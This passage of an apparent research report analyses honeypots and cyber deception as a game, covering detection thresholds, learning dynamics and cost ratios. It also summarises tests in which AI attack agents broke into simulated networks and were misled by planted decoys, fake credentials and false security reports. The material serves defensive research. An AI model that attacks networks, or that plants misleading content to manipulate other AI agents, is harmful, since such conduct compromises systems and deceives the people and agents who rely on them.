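The defender's payoff jumps at the deterrence threshold, and the attacker's detector adds another way for the defender to fall short of it. Eight honeypots are just enough to protect seven real machines from an attacker whose detector has β = 0.8 and α = 0.5. If β is really 0.85, the attacker does slightly better by using its detector than by withdrawing, and the defender's total falls from +7 to about −27. The attacker switches when β passes 0.84. A ninth honeypot raises that point to 0.94, and a tenth deters the attacker at any β as long as α stays at 0.5.

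Defenders do not know β to within a few hundredths. The earlier test of a detector on eight honeypots left a range for β from 0.16 to 0.84, and in *Rouxii* a page of instructions raised β on imitation SSH servers from 0.68 to 0.98. A defender therefore needs a margin large enough to cover a change of prompt, and adding a ninth or tenth honeypot falls far short of that.

Errors near the point where a detector's two error rates are equal have the opposite character. Pawlick and colleagues found that the defender's labels flip to their complements there. The running example with half the machines honeypots and α = 0.2 shows how much the labels change, and how little the payoffs do:

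| | β = 0.82 | β = 0.78 |
|---|---|---|
| Real machines labelled "honeypot" | 32% | 65% |
| Honeypots labelled "honeypot" | 89% | 12% |
| Defender's payoff per machine | −3.4 | −3.3 |
| Attacker's payoff per machine | +3.9 | +3.5 |

The attacker's strategy hardly changes. In both columns it follows the label when the detector is silent and does the opposite after an alarm, except in about 2 per cent of cases. A defender that believes β is 0.82 when it is 0.78 will use the wrong set of labels, but even an attacker that works this out gains only about 0.4 per machine.

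The flip is dangerous for an attacker that has learned what labels mean and stopped checking them. Suppose it has found on other networks that most labels are true, so it ignores its detector and attacks any machine labeled "real". It earns 3.9 against the labels in the left column, as much as the equilibrium strategy, but loses 7.0 per machine against those in the right column.

### Labels and trust as a two-by-two game

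A small table shows the learning problem. Suppose again that half the machines are honeypots and that the attacker has the detector from the published example, with β = 0.9 and α = 0.3. The defender labels either every machine truthfully or every machine falsely. The attacker follows the label unless the detector raises an alarm. After an alarm, it either still follows the label or does the opposite. Payoffs are per machine, with the defender's first.

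| | Attacker trusts after an alarm | Attacker distrusts after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful labels | −5.0, +7.5 | −2.6, +1.95 |
| False labels | +3.0, −11.0 | −4.2, +5.65 |

An attacker that trusts the labels judges every machine correctly when the labels are truthful and wrongly when they are false. An attacker that distrusts the labels judges 90 per cent of false ones correctly and 70 per cent of truthful ones, because the detector wrongly flags the other 30 per cent.

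The game has one equilibrium, which is mixed. The defender labels truthfully 75 per cent of the time, and the attacker trusts the label after one in six alarms. The payoffs are −3.0 and about +2.9, the same as in the full game. The full game's labelling probabilities differ somewhat because it lets the defender treat the two types of machine differently and lets the attacker withdraw after any alarm.

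Now let each player in turn choose its best reply to what the other is doing:

1. The defender labels truthfully, so the attacker trusts the labels and earns +7.5.
2. The defender switches to false labels, which raises its payoff from −5.0 to +3.0.
3. The attacker, losing 11 per machine, starts to distrust labels that set off an alarm, and earns +5.65.
4. Against a distrustful attacker, true labels do better, because the detector's false alarms then mislead it. The defender returns to truthful labels and gets −2.6 instead of −4.2.
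5. The attacker finds that the labels are true, trusts them again, and the cycle restarts.

No pair of choices in the table ends the sequence. How much each side gets on average depends on who adapts faster:

| Who adapts faster | Defender's average | Attacker's average |
|---|---|---|
| Neither, with equal time at each step | −2.2 | +1.0 |
| The attacker replies at once, the defender changes rarely | −4.6 | +6.6 |
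| The defender replies at once, the attacker changes rarely | +0.2 | −4.5 |
| Equilibrium play | −3.0 | +2.9 |

The middle rows assume that the slower side splits its time equally between its two options. An attacker stuck in the third row would do better to withdraw. The gap between the rows is almost 5 points per machine for the defender, much more than depends on the exact choice of equilibrium probabilities.

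Either side can stop adapting to the other and play its equilibrium probabilities. A defender that labels truthfully at random 75 per cent of the time gets −3.0 in both columns. Its share of true labels, β/(α + β), depends only on the attacker's detector, so the defender needs to know the detector but not the attacker's payoffs or habits. However, it gives up the chance to exploit an attacker that adapts slowly.

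Deterrence can cycle too. In the earlier example of a defender that can plant five honeypots for an upkeep of 2, intruders stay away once they know about the honeypots, so the defender saves money by removing them. The intruders find this out only when one of them tries again. The attacks then resume, and the defender plants honeypots again.

### Rules that learn gradually

The cycle may look like an artefact of a crude rule in which a player responds only to the last move. Better rules also use earlier rounds. In multiplicative weights, a standard learning algorithm, a player gives each option a weight and chooses options with probability proportional to their weights. After every round, the player multiplies each weight by e raised to η times that option's payoff. The step size η sets how much each round changes the weights.

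When both players in the table use this rule with η = 0.1 and start close to the equilibrium, their probabilities circle around it. Each circuit takes about 27 rounds and roughly doubles their distance from the equilibrium. With η = 0.01, a circuit takes about 270 rounds and adds about 8 per cent to the distance, so slower learning delays the departure but does not prevent it.

This is a general result for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Some of these games have an interior equilibrium, in which both players use all their options. Bailey and Piliouras (2018) proved in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* that multiplicative weights moves away from such an equilibrium and towards the boundary, where players almost never use some of their options. They argue that the result holds for different and even decreasing step sizes, and for a wider family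 of learning rules.

The two-by-two version of the honeypot game is equivalent to a zero-sum game, although the honeypot game itself is not zero-sum. Both payoffs in this version depend only on how often the attacker judges a machine correctly. If b is that frequency, the attacker gets 18.5b − 11 and the defender gets 3 − 8b, so one payoff rises as the other falls. Rescaling one player's payoffs is the same as changing that player's step size, which the theorem allows.

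Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, seem to reach a different conclusion. In their model of zero-sum games, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. Matching pennies, the simplest zero-sum game with a mixed equilibrium, is an example. *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games* (2023) describes its paths as following fixed curves around the equilibrium, neither approaching nor leaving it.

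*Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (Cheung, 2018) reconciled the two. Play recurs when learning is continuous, but with any constant step size, however small, play moves to the boundary. This matches the calculation above, where the outward drift per turn shrinks with η and is zero only when η is zero.

Real players see their opponents' individual moves, not the probabilities behind them, but the noise this adds does not make the equilibrium stable. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proves that when players update on these moves, their strategies also go to the boundary in every non-trivial two-player zero-sum game.

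*Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* explains that the time-average of the players' strategies does approach the equilibrium, as do their average payoffs, with an error that shrinks as the step size does. In the two-by-two game, the players' payoffs would average close to −3.0 and +2.9 over a long enough period, even if the defender spent long stretches labelling almost everything truthfully and then almost everything falsely.

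A defender can therefore use the equilibrium to plan for losses over many intrusions, but should not use it to predict what the next intruder will do. The published probabilities will also be a poor guide for an intruder that arrives during a period of false labels.

### How general the failure is

A defender who learns from experience usually doesn't know what an intrusion is worth to the intruder. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a learning process uncoupled if no player's adjustments depend on the other players' payoffs. They proved that no uncoupled process of the kind they consider, which adjusts smoothly from the players' current strategies, reaches equilibrium in every game, or even in every game that has only one equilibrium.

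One of their proofs uses three players with two options each, in which each player wants to do the opposite of the next. At the equilibrium, everyone plays each option half the time. Suppose player 1 has drifted to 55 per cent on one option while the others stay at 50. This would be the equilibrium if player 3's payoffs were slightly different, so a rule that always converges would have to keep player 1 there in that case. Player 1 cannot see player 3's payoffs, so it must also stay there in the original game. The same argument applies to the other two players. If no player corrects its own drift, the process as a whole moves away from the equilibrium in at least one direction.

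Hart and Mas-Colell's result does not apply to some families of games, including two-player zero-sum games, where each player can infer its opponent's payoffs from its own. The two-by-two game is zero-sum after rescaling, so its cycles come from the particular learning rule, and a different rule can avoid them. The full honeypot game is not exempt. Some attacks hurt both sides, so the defender can't infer the attacker's payoffs from its own.

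*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) proves a stronger impossibility theorem: in some games, no dynamics converge to the Nash equilibria, even if every player knows all the payoffs. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) shows how narrow this result is. The 2022 proof relies on a demanding definition of convergence and a three-by-three game that is degenerate, meaning that numerical coincidences leave a player with more equally good replies than usual.

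Biggar and colleagues construct processes that converge in every non-degenerate game, and almost all games are of this kind. The simplest process picks one equilibrium and moves straight towards it. But taking even one step requires finding that equilibrium, and nobody knows how to do this efficiently in general. The researchers conjecture that every process that always converges is similarly hard to compute, and give reasons why this may be difficult to prove.

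The honeypot game is two-by-two, and Biggar and colleagues note that in such games a continuous process can only settle down or cycle. Chaos becomes possible when the players have more options, such as several grades of machine, each with its own disguises.

Degeneracy also matters in practice, because a defender that sets the number of honeypots in its own interest will tend towards the one share of honeypots at which the game is degenerate. That share is the deterrence threshold, where the attacker does equally well by attacking or withdrawing against a defender that labels everything "real".

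### Learning rules that do settle

Xu and colleagues proved convergence for their version of the game, in which only honeypots can choose whether to look lively. Their players learn by fictitious play. Each player assumes that its opponent draws moves from a fixed distribution, estimates that distribution from all the opponent's past moves, and plays the best reply to the estimate.

In the two-by-two game, for example, if the players begin with truthful labels and trust, and an indifferent player repeats its last choice, the defender labels falsely from round 2 to round 13. By then the attacker has distrusted the labels for so long that truthful ones give the defender a higher payoff, and the defender labels truthfully from round 14 to round 57. After 61 rounds, the defender has labelled truthfully in 74 per cent of rounds, compared with 75 per cent in equilibrium, and the attacker has trusted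 in 23 per cent, compared with 17 per cent. The frequencies approach the equilibrium, but each player still repeats the same choice for long stretches.

The attacker in Xu and colleagues' model cannot see which machines are honeypots, so it infers how honeypots behave by counting how many machines look lively overall and subtracting the share it would expect from real machines. The defender counts how often the attacker attacks lively machines and quiet ones. The defender then has two options and the attacker has four, and fictitious play approaches equilibrium in every non-degenerate game in which one player has only two options.

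The convergence theorem requires the defender's honeypot share to differ, if only slightly, from the share that is best for it, because the equilibria on either side of that threshold meet there. In the worked example where half the real machines look lively, the best share is 27.9 per cent and the paper uses 28.9. The theorem also excludes one value of γ, the share of real machines that look lively. In the example the excluded value is 25 per cent, where the lively real machines as a group are worth exactly as much to an attacker as the quiet ones.

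After about 10,000 rounds in the simulation of this example, the attack rate on lively machines settled at the predicted 80 per cent and the share of lively honeypots at 35 per cent. A round is one encounter with one machine, so an attacker that met ten machines per intrusion would need about 1,000 intrusions to reach these rates. When 85 per cent of real machines were lively, the attacker learned to attack everything within a few rounds, because the equilibrium in that case involves no randomising.

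The result also requires the attacker to know the honeypot share and γ. Small errors grow when the attacker infers how many honeypots are lively, because it attributes any surplus or shortage of lively machines to the honeypots, which are a minority. With 28.9 per cent honeypots, an attacker that believes 45 per cent of real machines are lively, when 50 per cent are, would estimate that 47 per cent of honeypots are lively, when 35 per cent are.

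Under other learning rules, the play itself converges, not just its average. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) proved this in *Last-Iterate Convergence* for optimistic multiplicative weights in zero-sum games. The optimistic rule counts the latest payoffs twice and subtracts those of the round before, which extrapolates the latest change. In the two-by-two game with η = 0.1, each turn around the equilibrium cuts the distance to it by about half, whereas the ordinary rule doubled it.

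Both players have to use the rule, and the defender can't choose the intruder's algorithm. If only the defender uses the rule, the two effects nearly cancel and the distance grows by about 5 per cent per turn. Convergence can also take a long time in some games, which *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (2026) examines.

Hart and Mas-Colell's later paper, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, showed that players who sometimes try options at random and remember some of the past can find an equilibrium without knowing each other's payoffs. If the game has an equilibrium in which no player randomises, remembering two rounds is enough. The honeypot game has no such equilibrium in its middle range, so the two-round result does not apply there.

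A penalty for lying can stop the cycle even when players only respond to the last move. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, analyse a sender whose penalty grows as its report departs further from the truthful one. Repeated best replies converge in their model, whether the receiver starts by believing every report or none. In the two-by-two game, a penalty of more than 8 for each falsely labelled machine would make truthful labels the defender's best choice against either reply. The attacker would then trust every label. Play would be stable, but the defender would get −5.0 per machine instead of −3.0, before any penalties.

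### Language models that copy the equilibrium

Defenders can avoid learning from encounters by computing the equilibrium beforehand and teaching it to a program. *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* does this for honeypots placed along the connections of a network. The attacker chooses a path from its entry point to a valuable machine, and the game is zero-sum. Whenever a machine leaves the network, the paths change and the defender has to solve the game again, which is too slow for large networks because the number of possible placements grows very quickly.

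The researchers solved 270 games on simulated networks of 8 to 25 machines and used the solutions to fine-tune six openly available language models. They then tested the models on 1,524 unseen departures. Each model had to give a probability for every permitted placement. The researchers scored the answer by its exploitability, which is how much worse the defender does than in equilibrium when the attacker knows the probabilities and picks the best path against them.

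Without fine-tuning, no model, including four proprietary ones, did as well as a defender that gave every placement the same probability. Untuned models also did worse when a machine's departure barely changed the equilibrium than when it changed it a lot, which suggests that they did not consider whether the missing machine was on an attack path. Fine-tuning reduced exploitability in all six open models and corrected this pattern, and modest fine-tuned models beat every untuned one. The tuned models' remaining shortfall came mainly from answers in an invalid form, and less from inaccurate probabilities.

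A defender that copies an equilibrium avoids the convergence problem, because in a zero-sum game equilibrium placement guarantees it a minimum payoff whatever the attacker does, even if the attacker is still learning. This guarantee depends on the assumed map and the defender's own losses being right. It holds even if the attacker values the machines differently, though the attacker's choices may then surprise the defender. But an attacker that finds a connection missing from the map can take a path that the program never considered.

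The model learns from the solver's answers, and its attacker is a calculation that always finds the best path. Neither the solver nor the attacker adapts from game to game as a human or AI opponent would. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) put live opponents on both sides but did not train them against each other. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked simulated networks while another AI agent, with a 30-minute head start, defended them.

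All ten intrusions on a company network succeeded, and all ten on a military network ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. The results were the same for every attacker profile and both defender models, so the network mattered more than the players. In eight of the ten successful intrusions, the attacker used the defender's own tool for managing its machines to control them. A defender that learned between intrusions would have protected that tool differently, which would have changed the game for the next attacker.

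Most of the learning the theory describes has to happen between intrusions like these. The attacker compromised the company network within two or three hours, so neither side had much time to estimate the other's frequencies. An attacker's operator can carry lessons from one intrusion to the next, and a decoy vendor can collect them from many customers. But a company that suffers one serious intrusion in several years has very little to learn from.

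### Better detectors and the patch cycle

So far the detector's error rates have been fixed, but attackers look for new tests and defenders remove the differences that the tests rely on. Many honeypots are copies of the same program, so a fingerprint, meaning a difference that gives the program away, works against every copy that still has it. A patch removes the fingerprint from every copy whose operator installs it, and the attacker has to find another to detect those copies.

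For one network, detection therefore moves in steps. Suppose the defender has seven real machines and five identical honeypots, and that attackers know the share of honeypots. While attackers have no reliable fingerprint for the honeypots, they withdraw and the defender's total is +7. Once they have one, they attack the seven real machines and skip the honeypots, and the total is −70. If attackers can recognise the honeypots for a fraction f of the time, the defender's average is 7 − 77f, which is negative when f exceeds one eleventh, or about five weeks a year.

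Many of the honeypots Vetterl and Clayton found had gone far longer than that without an update. Installing the patch promptly is then worth more than adding honeypots, since extra copies with the same fingerprint deter nobody. A network that mixes two unrelated honeypot programs loses less when attackers find a fingerprint for one. If it runs five of each, an attacker that recognises one program still faces five honeypots it cannot tell apart from the seven real machines, which is enough to deter it.

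A decoy that fools one copy of an AI attacker tends to keep fooling the other copies until the operator changes the model or its instructions. The explanation of honeypot signs in *Rouxii* worked as a patch of this kind, and operators can add a page of text faster than most companies update their software.

The cycle can end in two ways. When the differences between the honeypot and the genuine program lie in the software, each patch shrinks them until the attacker's test becomes useless, and the game returns to the one without a detector.

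Other differences between honeypots and real systems come from a honeypot's purpose, so no patch can remove them. For example, its operator won't let it attack others. If the attacker can repeatedly test for such a difference without much risk, its detector approaches perfect accuracy, and the honeypots no longer protect anything.

Pawlick and Zhu found equilibria in which neither side randomises at both extremes, for any share of honeypots. In between, the cycles described above are possible, and better detectors change how much the cycles matter. The table shows detectors with equal rates of false alarms and missed lies. Its last column gives the most an attacker could add to its payoff by learning how the defender labels its machines, when half of them are honeypots.

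| Error rate | Honeypot shares at which the attacker acts on the alarm | Most that learning the labels can add, per machine |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% to 73% | 3.7 |
| 10% | 7% to 86% | 1.9 |
| 2% | 1.4% to 97% | 0.4 |

As detectors improve, the alarm determines the attacker's action in almost every network, but the defender's labels matter less. An attacker whose detector has a 2 per cent error rate can follow it and ignore the defender's past behaviour. The two sides can then learn little about each other from the labels, and the remaining contest is over the detector itself.

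## How automation changes what each side pays

The deterrence threshold in the running example depends on the attacker losing 22 when it attacks a honeypot. A program that can start another intrusion straight away may lose much less. If it loses 2 and still gains 15 from a real machine, the threshold falls from 59.5 per cent real machines to 2/17, or about 12 per cent. To deter it, a defender with seven real machines then needs 53 honeypots instead of five. With fewer, an attacker that knows about the honeypots attacks everything, just as an unaware attacker would.

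### Which costs fall

Pawlick and Zhu include the cost of an attack in both the 15 an attacker gains from a real machine and the 22 it loses on a honeypot, but they do not give that cost separately. If it is 2, a real machine is worth 17 before the cost, and the additional loss on a honeypot is 20.

| Attacker | Cost of an attempt | Additional loss on a honeypot | Deterrence threshold (share of real machines) | Honeypots needed beside seven real machines |
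|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 2 | 20 | 59.5% | 5 |
| Free attempts | 0 | 20 | 54% | 6 |
| Nothing to lose from exposure | 2 | 0 | 12% | 53 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0% | No number is enough |

With this split, free attempts alone hardly change the threshold. They would matter more if the attempt made up a larger share of the 22. If it made up 12, free attempts would lower the threshold to 27 per cent. The fall to 12 per cent comes from a reduction in the additional loss the attacker suffers when the defender observes it. So the main question about an AI attacker is how much it still loses when it touches a honeypot.

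### What contact with a decoy still costs

An intruder that moves quickly can hardly avoid exposure. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* (November 2026) reports 59 runs of the ARTEX attack program in Amazon's cloud. Every run touched a decoy, most within five minutes. But an alarm harms the attacker only if the defender acts on it.

Suppose the defender cancels the stolen password as soon as the attacker touches a honeypot. This does not deter an attacker that is already inside, since leaving would also mean giving up the remaining machines. With five honeypots beside the seven real machines, an attacker that loses only 2 on a honeypot compromises 1.2 real machines on average before the defender shuts it out, and earns about 15.5. It will come back as long as a new way in costs less than that. With 20 honeypots, it will come back only if a new way in costs less than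 about 3. Deterrence then depends on the price of a fresh password or an unused software flaw, instead of on the loss of 22 as in the original game.

Honeypots also record the attacker's tools. If the defender shares the recording, a method that would have worked on a hundred other networks loses value on all of them. This loss is therefore largest for an operator that runs many copies with the same tools, though it may be shrinking. Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues (2026), in *Make the Adversary Spend More*, argue that language models make malware cheaper to write and adapt, which would make exposed tools cheaper to replace.

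If nobody responds to the alarm, the attacker loses only the computing it used. The attacker in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* counts this loss when it ranks its targets. It rates the severity of each machine's flaw from 0 to 1 and multiplies that by an estimate of how genuine the machine looks. It then subtracts 0.438 times the estimated risk that the machine is a honeypot, a penalty based on what a simpler strategy lost by entering honeypots.

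If the estimate were a true probability, this attacker would enter a machine with a severe flaw (0.98) whenever the machine was more than 31 per cent likely to be real. For a flaw of medium severity (0.5), the threshold would be 47 per cent. The attacker also lowers its rating of machines on which it has already spent money, and lowers it more when it is spending faster than planned. An attacker like this turns down some machines, but it accepts odds that the attacker in the running example would refuse.

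### Deterring the attacker or keeping it busy

Cantelli-Forti and colleagues write the attacker's condition for carrying on as

p × q × V − C > 0,

where V is the asset's value to the attacker, p is the perceived chance of reaching it, q is how authentic and useful the attacker expects it to be, and C is the cost of the operation. V can differ greatly from what the asset is worth to its owner. In their example, a patent that cost its owner a million dollars to develop is worth far more to a competitor that already has production lines and customers.

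The running example fits this condition. Let the attacker be certain to reach whatever it attacks (p = 1), let q be the share of real machines, and let V = 17 and C = 2. The attack is worthwhile if 17q exceeds 2, so q must be above about 12 per cent. The original threshold of 59.5 per cent also includes the expected loss from exposure, 20(1 − q), in C.

A defender can lower p by hiding the way to the asset, lower q by making the attacker doubt what it finds, or raise C by wasting the attacker's effort. To deter the attacker, the defender should lower q until the whole expression is negative. To keep the attacker busy, it should instead keep q high, so that the attacker keeps working on something worthless while the defender watches.

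*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) shows both effects in a simulation of a related problem, in which AI agents pose as victims to waste scammers' time. The fake victims extracted 39 pieces of information per 1,000 contacts when they made up 10 per cent of the targets. The yield peaked at about 81 when they made up roughly 45 per cent, then fell as scammers became more suspicious. The scammers' average earnings turned negative only above a 55 per cent share. In this simulation, a defender that wants the most information would therefore use fewer fake victims than it takes to make the scam unprofitable.

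The same choice arises with the honeypots. Against an attacker that loses only 2, a defender with 52 honeypots would get 52 × 5 − 70 = +190, because the attacker attacks them all. Adding a fifty-third would deter the attacker and reduce the total to +7. But the +190 is not believable, because a defender doesn't learn 52 times as much from watching the same attack 52 times. If only the first observed attack were worth 5, the defender would get −65 without deterrence, and the fifty-third honeypot would be well worth adding.

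Cantelli-Forti and colleagues expect deterrence to work mainly on opportunistic attackers, for whom any one target is worth little. An attacker with a specific mission may value the asset so highly that the attack remains worthwhile whatever decoys the defender uses. The defender can then hope only to delay the attack and gain information.

### The Deception Exchange Rate

To compare decoys by what they cost each side, Cantelli-Forti and colleagues define the Deception Exchange Rate:

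DER = attacker effort burned / defender resources spent.

One method estimates each attacker's effort from time spent in the decoy, number of commands, number of return visits, and complexity of the tools uploaded. The evaluator divides each measure by its highest recorded value and chooses how much weight to give it. Attackers that matter more to the defender count for more. For the defender, the method adds up shared infrastructure, storage for each attacker, AI computing, staff time, and the risk that the decoy itself creates.

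In the worked example, an attacker runs 18 commands in a session, against a maximum of about 40. It visits twice and stays about a third as long as the longest visitor. Weighting these measures equally gives an effort of 0.29. The defender uses about 4,900 tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) and 0.3 watt-hours of electricity, which gives a normalised cost of 0.6. Dividing effort by cost gives a rate of about 0.5.

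Each figure is relative to the busiest sessions on record, so the value does not mean that the defender spent twice as much as the attacker. The researchers call the value illustrative and recommend the rate only for ranking decoys under the same weights.

The researchers' honeypot imitates a remote-login server. Conventional honeypot software answers the commands it can handle, and a language model running on the defender's own hardware answers the rest. Storing earlier replies, shortening the conversation history and handling more commands without the model cut token use from about 13,100 per session to 4,900, or 63 per cent, and calls to the model from ten to four. These figures come from single sessions, run one at a time. The researchers did not measure what an attacker spends, or whether the decoy holds an attacker's attention as long after these changes.

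The four measures of effort are also better suited to people than to programs. Typing a thousand commands takes a human intruder a day, but a program may send them in a few seconds. In one run described in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, ARTEX sent 31,409 requests to an address that did not exist, all within 133 seconds. Counting commands would make this look like an enormous effort. The exchange could even have favoured the attacker if the decoy had passed every request to a language model. At about 1,200 tokens per request, the decoy would have processed some 38 million tokens, whereas storing one reply and repeating it would have taken almost no computation.

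For AI attackers, money is a better measure. *Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) recorded the running costs of both sides. Five inexpensive language models served as honeypots by imitating 16 web applications, and AI attackers, including the coding agents Claude Code and Gemini CLI, tried to break in with up to $10 per attempt. The researchers told the attackers to give up if they saw they could not succeed. On average, the honeypots cost less to run than the attackers.

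The attackers sent an average of 78.5 requests to the language-model honeypots, compared with 30.7 to simple ones with scripted replies. In most configurations, they identified well under 40 per cent of the language-model honeypots. Instructing the honeypot to persuade the attacker that the application was secure made the encounters considerably longer. Despite the shorter encounters, a scripted honeypot may be the better bargain for a defender that only wants to waste the attacker's money, because it has no model to pay for.

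### Tracebit's cost figures

The largest published effects on attackers' costs come from Tracebit, which sells decoys. Townsend (2026) reported in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* that the company's traps cut attack success by up to 91 per cent and made a successful attack 23 times as expensive. These figures compare networks that had ordinary decoys as tripwires with networks that also had all nine of Tracebit's new techniques. Besides the false security report, these included encrypted files that take work to crack and a recovery service that makes the attacker wait and retry.

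| Measure | Tripwires only | All nine techniques added |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached at least one objective | 70 of 71 | 13 of 70 |
| Runs that reached one within five minutes | 41 of 71 | 0 of 70 |
| Objectives reached per run | 2.48 | 0.23 |
| Model cost per objective (six models) | $1.33 | $31.10 |

Objectives reached per run fell by 91 per cent, and the share of runs with any success fell by 81 per cent. Tracebit calculates the cost per objective by dividing all model spending, including spending on failed runs, by the number of objectives reached. Most of the 23-fold increase in that cost therefore comes from the drop in objectives per run, which accounts for a factor of about 11. Higher spending per run accounts for the remaining factor of about 2. The split is approximate because the cost figure leaves out GPT-5.6 Cyber, whose cost records were incomplete.

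C is still very small in the attacker's condition. An attacker who values an objective at more than $31 recovers the cost of the model, though that figure excludes cloud infrastructure and whatever the attacker paid for first access. The increase was smaller for the strongest model, OpenAI's Astra. Each run cost $21.77 instead of $5.55 and reached 1.1 objectives instead of 2.4, so the cost per objective rose less than ninefold, from about $2.30 to about $20.

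Repeated attempts weaken the result further. Astra reached an objective in eight of its ten runs against all nine techniques. Two independent runs would therefore succeed at least once about 96 per cent of the time, for a total of about $44. Operators of the four models that never succeeded would gain more by switching to Astra than by trying again. Tracebit notes that some attackers have plenty of time and money and can run attempts in parallel, and values stopping them above making their attacks more expensive.

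Slowing the attacker may help the defender more than raising the attacker's bill. Astra's runs took 81 minutes on average instead of 9, and none of the 70 runs against all nine techniques reached an objective in the first five minutes, a checkpoint that Tracebit calls exploratory. A defender that shut the intruder out within five minutes of the start would have stopped all 70, but only 30 of the 71 runs against tripwires alone.

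Tracebit's tests did not include such a response. According to Tracebit, a run ends when the attacker compromises the environment, gives up or runs out of time, so an alarm has no consequences. The tests therefore measure wasted effort and misdirection but not exposure, which accounts for most of the loss in the running example.

Each combination of model and technique had about ten runs, all in one kind of environment. Tracebit's engineers use results from the range to adjust their traps, so the traps may fit these models and this environment better than other models and environments.

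### Many copies against many decoys

Automation also lets each side spread its losses over many encounters. An operator can run many copies of an attacker and pool what they find. In the earlier network of seven real machines and five identical honeypots, an attacker earns about 15.5 before the defender shuts it out. An attacker that can recognise the honeypots takes all seven real machines and earns 105. The operator can therefore sacrifice several copies to learn how to recognise one honeypot program, and recover the loss on the next network that uses it.

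Copies of an attacking agent that pool information can also spread mistakes. In 147 of the 176 recorded runs in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, ARTEX's shared database returned records from other tasks. If one copy records a planted password as genuine, every copy that reads the record may waste time on it. The defender can pool information too, because one copy's tools and habits help the defender recognise the others.

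Decoys have become cheap to design. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, planning the fake pages and credentials for one application took 7 to 16 minutes and cost a median of $2.00 to $2.40, not counting hosting and maintenance. The basic version made no calls to a language model during an attack. The augmented version, which adds decoys during the attack, cost another $1.80 to $1.90 per attack without a statistically significant improvement.

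*HydraPoT* (Saengtong and Janpuangtong, 2026) describes a way to reduce the cost of honeypots that use a language model throughout. The system sends simple commands to scripted software or a small model and only the difficult ones to an expensive model. In the paper's case study, this cut operating costs by a factor of 3.7 and kept realism close to that of a honeypot that used the expensive model for everything.

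Keeping decoys consistent is harder. According to Cantelli-Forti and colleagues, language-model honeypots fail mainly because they don't maintain a consistent state when an attacker keeps probing. For example, they omit files the attacker created or list a directory differently the second time. Conventional honeypots have a related weakness, since many reset between visits, so a backdoor left on one visit is gone on the next.

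The proposed stateful decoys keep a separate, lasting copy of the fake machine for each attacker. A database records every file, password and change, and the language model only turns these records into believable output. When someone connects, the system estimates which earlier attacker they are. Use of a backdoor that an earlier attacker planted is stronger evidence than a matching internet address. Until the evidence is clear, the system shows only details consistent with all the likely histories. The tested prototype did not yet include these parts.

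A stateful decoy that gives each attacker a separate copy of the machine can be exposed when the attackers are copies of one program. One copy of the program can create a file and another can look for it. On a real machine, the second copy would normally find the file. On the decoy, it would find the file only if the decoy had recognised the two as the same attacker. The test takes almost no effort and would rarely mistake a real machine for a decoy. To pass it, the defender has to link the copies of the program, even if they arrive from different addresses with different passwords.

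Tracebit ran into similar problems in its test range, which can run 120 environments of about 300 resources each. In early versions, the AI attackers noticed that the cloud was fake and found traces left by earlier attackers. Tracebit now makes each simulated business consistent, so that its software's access roles match its documents, backups and code, and starts every run from a blank copy.

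## What deception implies for the balance of attack and defence

The offence-defence balance compares how much an attacker must spend to succeed with how much a defender must spend to prevent it. Decoys shift the balance towards defence if they raise attackers' costs by more than they raise defenders' costs. The models can show whether this happens in a single network with fixed payoffs. For networks in general, the effect also depends on who deploys decoys, how fast attackers learn to recognise them, and how well attackers can deceive defenders in return.

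### What the balance measures

Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, defines the balance for a particular pair of opponents by comparing the value of the attack less its cost with the value of the defence less its cost. Her main case is Stuxnet, the malware the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant. In the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, a summary of the article, she estimates that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran and set the nuclear programme back by less than three months. But both sides valued the programme at far more than they spent, so even an inefficient attack could be worth making.

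Tracebit's decoys made each objective cost the attacker 23 times as much, but an attacker that earns $10,000 from each objective would lose only 0.3 per cent of its profit.

Slayton concludes that nobody can assess the balance of attack and defence for cyberspace as a whole, only for specific operations between specific opponents. Tests with AI attackers support her conclusion. Balassone and colleagues report that in earlier experiments an AI attacker with no opponent took about 4 hours to compromise a company network and about 48 hours to compromise a military one. The difference came from the layout of the networks.

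The effect of decoys is also hard to measure because their main effect in theory is deterrence, which leaves no trace. A company that sees fewer intrusions cannot tell whether its honeypots scared attackers away or nobody tried. It can count alarms and the hours that intruders waste, but those come from the attackers it failed to deter.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance and the Character of Cyber Conflict* (2025), a literature review, reports that scholars lean towards the view that offence now has the advantage, but do not agree. It examines only which way AI will shift the balance, whichever side is ahead now. The matching question for decoys is whether they become more useful to defenders as attackers automate.

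### Deception and growing investment

Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay argued in *Weaving Tangled Webs* (2015) that people who think cyberspace favours the attacker have mistaken the ease of deception for the ease of attack. Intruders depend on deception, since they succeed by passing for legitimate users or harmless software. But they must also show restraint, because a careless move against a complex target can ruin the operation or provoke retaliation. Defenders can conceal and mislead too, with the advantage that the intruder is operating inside their systems.

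Their argument doesn't cover what happens when both sides spend more. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled this for attacks that exploit software flaws. They found that growing investment by both sides favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

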